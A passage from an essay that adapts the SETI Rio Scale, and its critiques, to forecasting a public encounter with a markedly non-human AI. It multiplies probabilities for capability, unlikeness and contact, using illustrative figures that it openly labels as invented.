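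They also have a way to tell the public how excited to be. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, revised an older scale into a questionnaire that anyone can fill in. The Rio score is

*R* = *Q* × δ,

where *Q* is how much the discovery would matter if it were real, and δ is the probability that it is real. The questionnaire awards points as follows:

| Part | Question | Points |
|---|---|---|
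| *Q* | How close is the source? | 0 to 4 |
| *Q* | Could we communicate with it? | 0 to 4 |
| *Q* | Does the sender know about us? | −1 to 2 |
| *A* | Did something really happen, and can others observe it again? | Up to 10 |
| *B* | How sure are we that the instrument did not cause it? | Up to 10 |
| *C* | How sure are we that neither nature nor people caused it? | Up to 10 |

The last three scores give *J* = *A* + *B* + *C* − 20, and δ = 10^((*J* − 10)/2). A *J* of 10 means certainty, and each two-point drop makes the claim ten times less likely to be true. A message aimed at us from a star 20 light-years away, which we could answer in the same code, would have a *Q* of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. Its Rio score would be 7 if we were certain it was real, 0.7 if we thought there was a 10% chance, and 0.07 if we thought there was a 1% chance.

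*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) applied the scale to a real radio signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun. The signal also had a *Q* of 7, but its δ was only 0.00001, so its Rio score was practically zero. The researchers found similar signals at other frequencies, and the spacing between them suggested that they came from human-made electronics. They complained that the scale barely distinguishes between signals that score less than 1, which includes every signal so far.

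In *Deconstructing the Rio Scale*, Traphagan (2019) considers the scale conceptually flawed and thinks nobody should use it to inform the public. One weakness is that the three credibility scores overlap, as Forgan and colleagues acknowledge. If a single doubt about a telescope halves the probabilities behind both *A* and *B*, it is counted twice, and their product falls to a quarter of its previous value.

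The questionnaire also sensibly guards against wishful thinking by taking a point off a claim if the people who report the signal had predicted that such a signal would reveal aliens. Losing a point makes the claim about three times less likely. AI companies, too, often predict remarkable abilities and then announce that their own models have them.

Researchers have proposed several scales for AI, but they measure other things. Morris and colleagues grade capability. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale* assigns each risk to humanity a colour, and AI is red. Science 2.0's *A Torino Scale for Artificial Intelligence and What to Do With It* combines the likelihood of various AI threats with their severity, but calls its own values "totally arbitrary". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades how independently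 an AI does science, and recommends reporting this separately from its capability, its reliability and the importance of its discoveries.

Feng and colleagues come closest, with one scale for how much of a mathematical result is the AI's own work and another for its importance. In February 2026, their best fully autonomous result was publishable but not a major advance. The Riemann proof would presumably reach the top level of importance, which they illustrate with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts could disagree about whether Alpöge's early idea makes the proof a collaboration. Neither scale measures whether the reasoning is unlike a human's.

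A Rio-style scale for encounters would need separate credibility scores for capability and unlikeness. With the Riemann proof, for example, the achievement is hardly in doubt, but the claim that it reveals an alien way of thinking is far less credible, because the proof's strangeness might come from haste and padding, much as a strange radio signal might come from the telescope.

### From a capability forecast to an encounter forecast

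Multiplying probabilities, as the Rio Scale does, can also turn a forecast of capability into a forecast of an encounter. To avoid counting the same doubt twice, each probability after the first has to assume that the earlier conditions hold:

P(encounter) = P(capable) × P(unlike, if capable) × P(contact, if capable and unlike).

Suppose the deadline is the end of 2027. "Capable" means that TED-AI exists by then, "unlike" means that it is markedly unlike a human mind, and "contact" means that people outside the company can interact with it and recognise that it is both capable and unlike. The first row below is an illustration that takes its 0.5 for capability from the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, which assumes no deliberate slowdown. The row's other two figures are invented. The remaining rows replace these inputs with a sceptic's, also invented, first one at a time and then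 all together.

| Inputs | Capable | Unlike | Contact | Encounter before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Sceptical about capability | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Sceptical about unlikeness | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Sceptical about contact | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Sceptical about all three | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.009 |

Someone who thinks TED-AI is as likely as not before 2028 can therefore still think an encounter with it by then is unlikely. The full sceptic puts the chance just below 1%, about 17 times lower than in the illustration, but doesn't rule out any of the three conditions.

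The figure for contact depends heavily on when in 2027 the system arrives. Suppose the 0.5 for capability consists of a 0.2 chance of arrival by the end of September and a 0.3 chance in the last three months. If outsiders have an 0.8 chance of meeting and recognising an early arrival before the year ends, but only an 0.3 chance with a late one, the figure for contact is

(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.5.

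If outsiders had another year to meet the same system, the figure might rise to 0.8, and the chance of an encounter would rise from 0.15 to 0.24.

An encounter could also involve AI less capable than TED-AI. Anyone who counts the AI behind this year's mathematical results as highly capable can set the first probability to 1. The other two probabilities would then need new estimates, because current systems have stranger gaps in their abilities than TED-AI would, and the public can already use many of these systems.

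The probability of unlikeness has the least evidence of the three. Forecasters have published many dates for capability, and some of those forecasters have track records. For contact, past releases show how long companies keep models to themselves, but give little evidence about whether users would recognise what they had met. The evidence on unlikeness is mixed and comes mostly from models far weaker than TED-AI, and nobody has agreed on how large a difference would count as marked. If that probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the illustration's 0.15 could range from 0.025 to 0.225.

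A forecasting site could make the question answerable by setting the resolution criteria in advance. For example, it could ask whether, if TED-AI exists by a given date, at least seven of ten independent researchers will judge its reasoning or aims to be outside the normal human range. The researchers would need to study the system's inner workings as well as its answers, so the company that built it would have to give them access.
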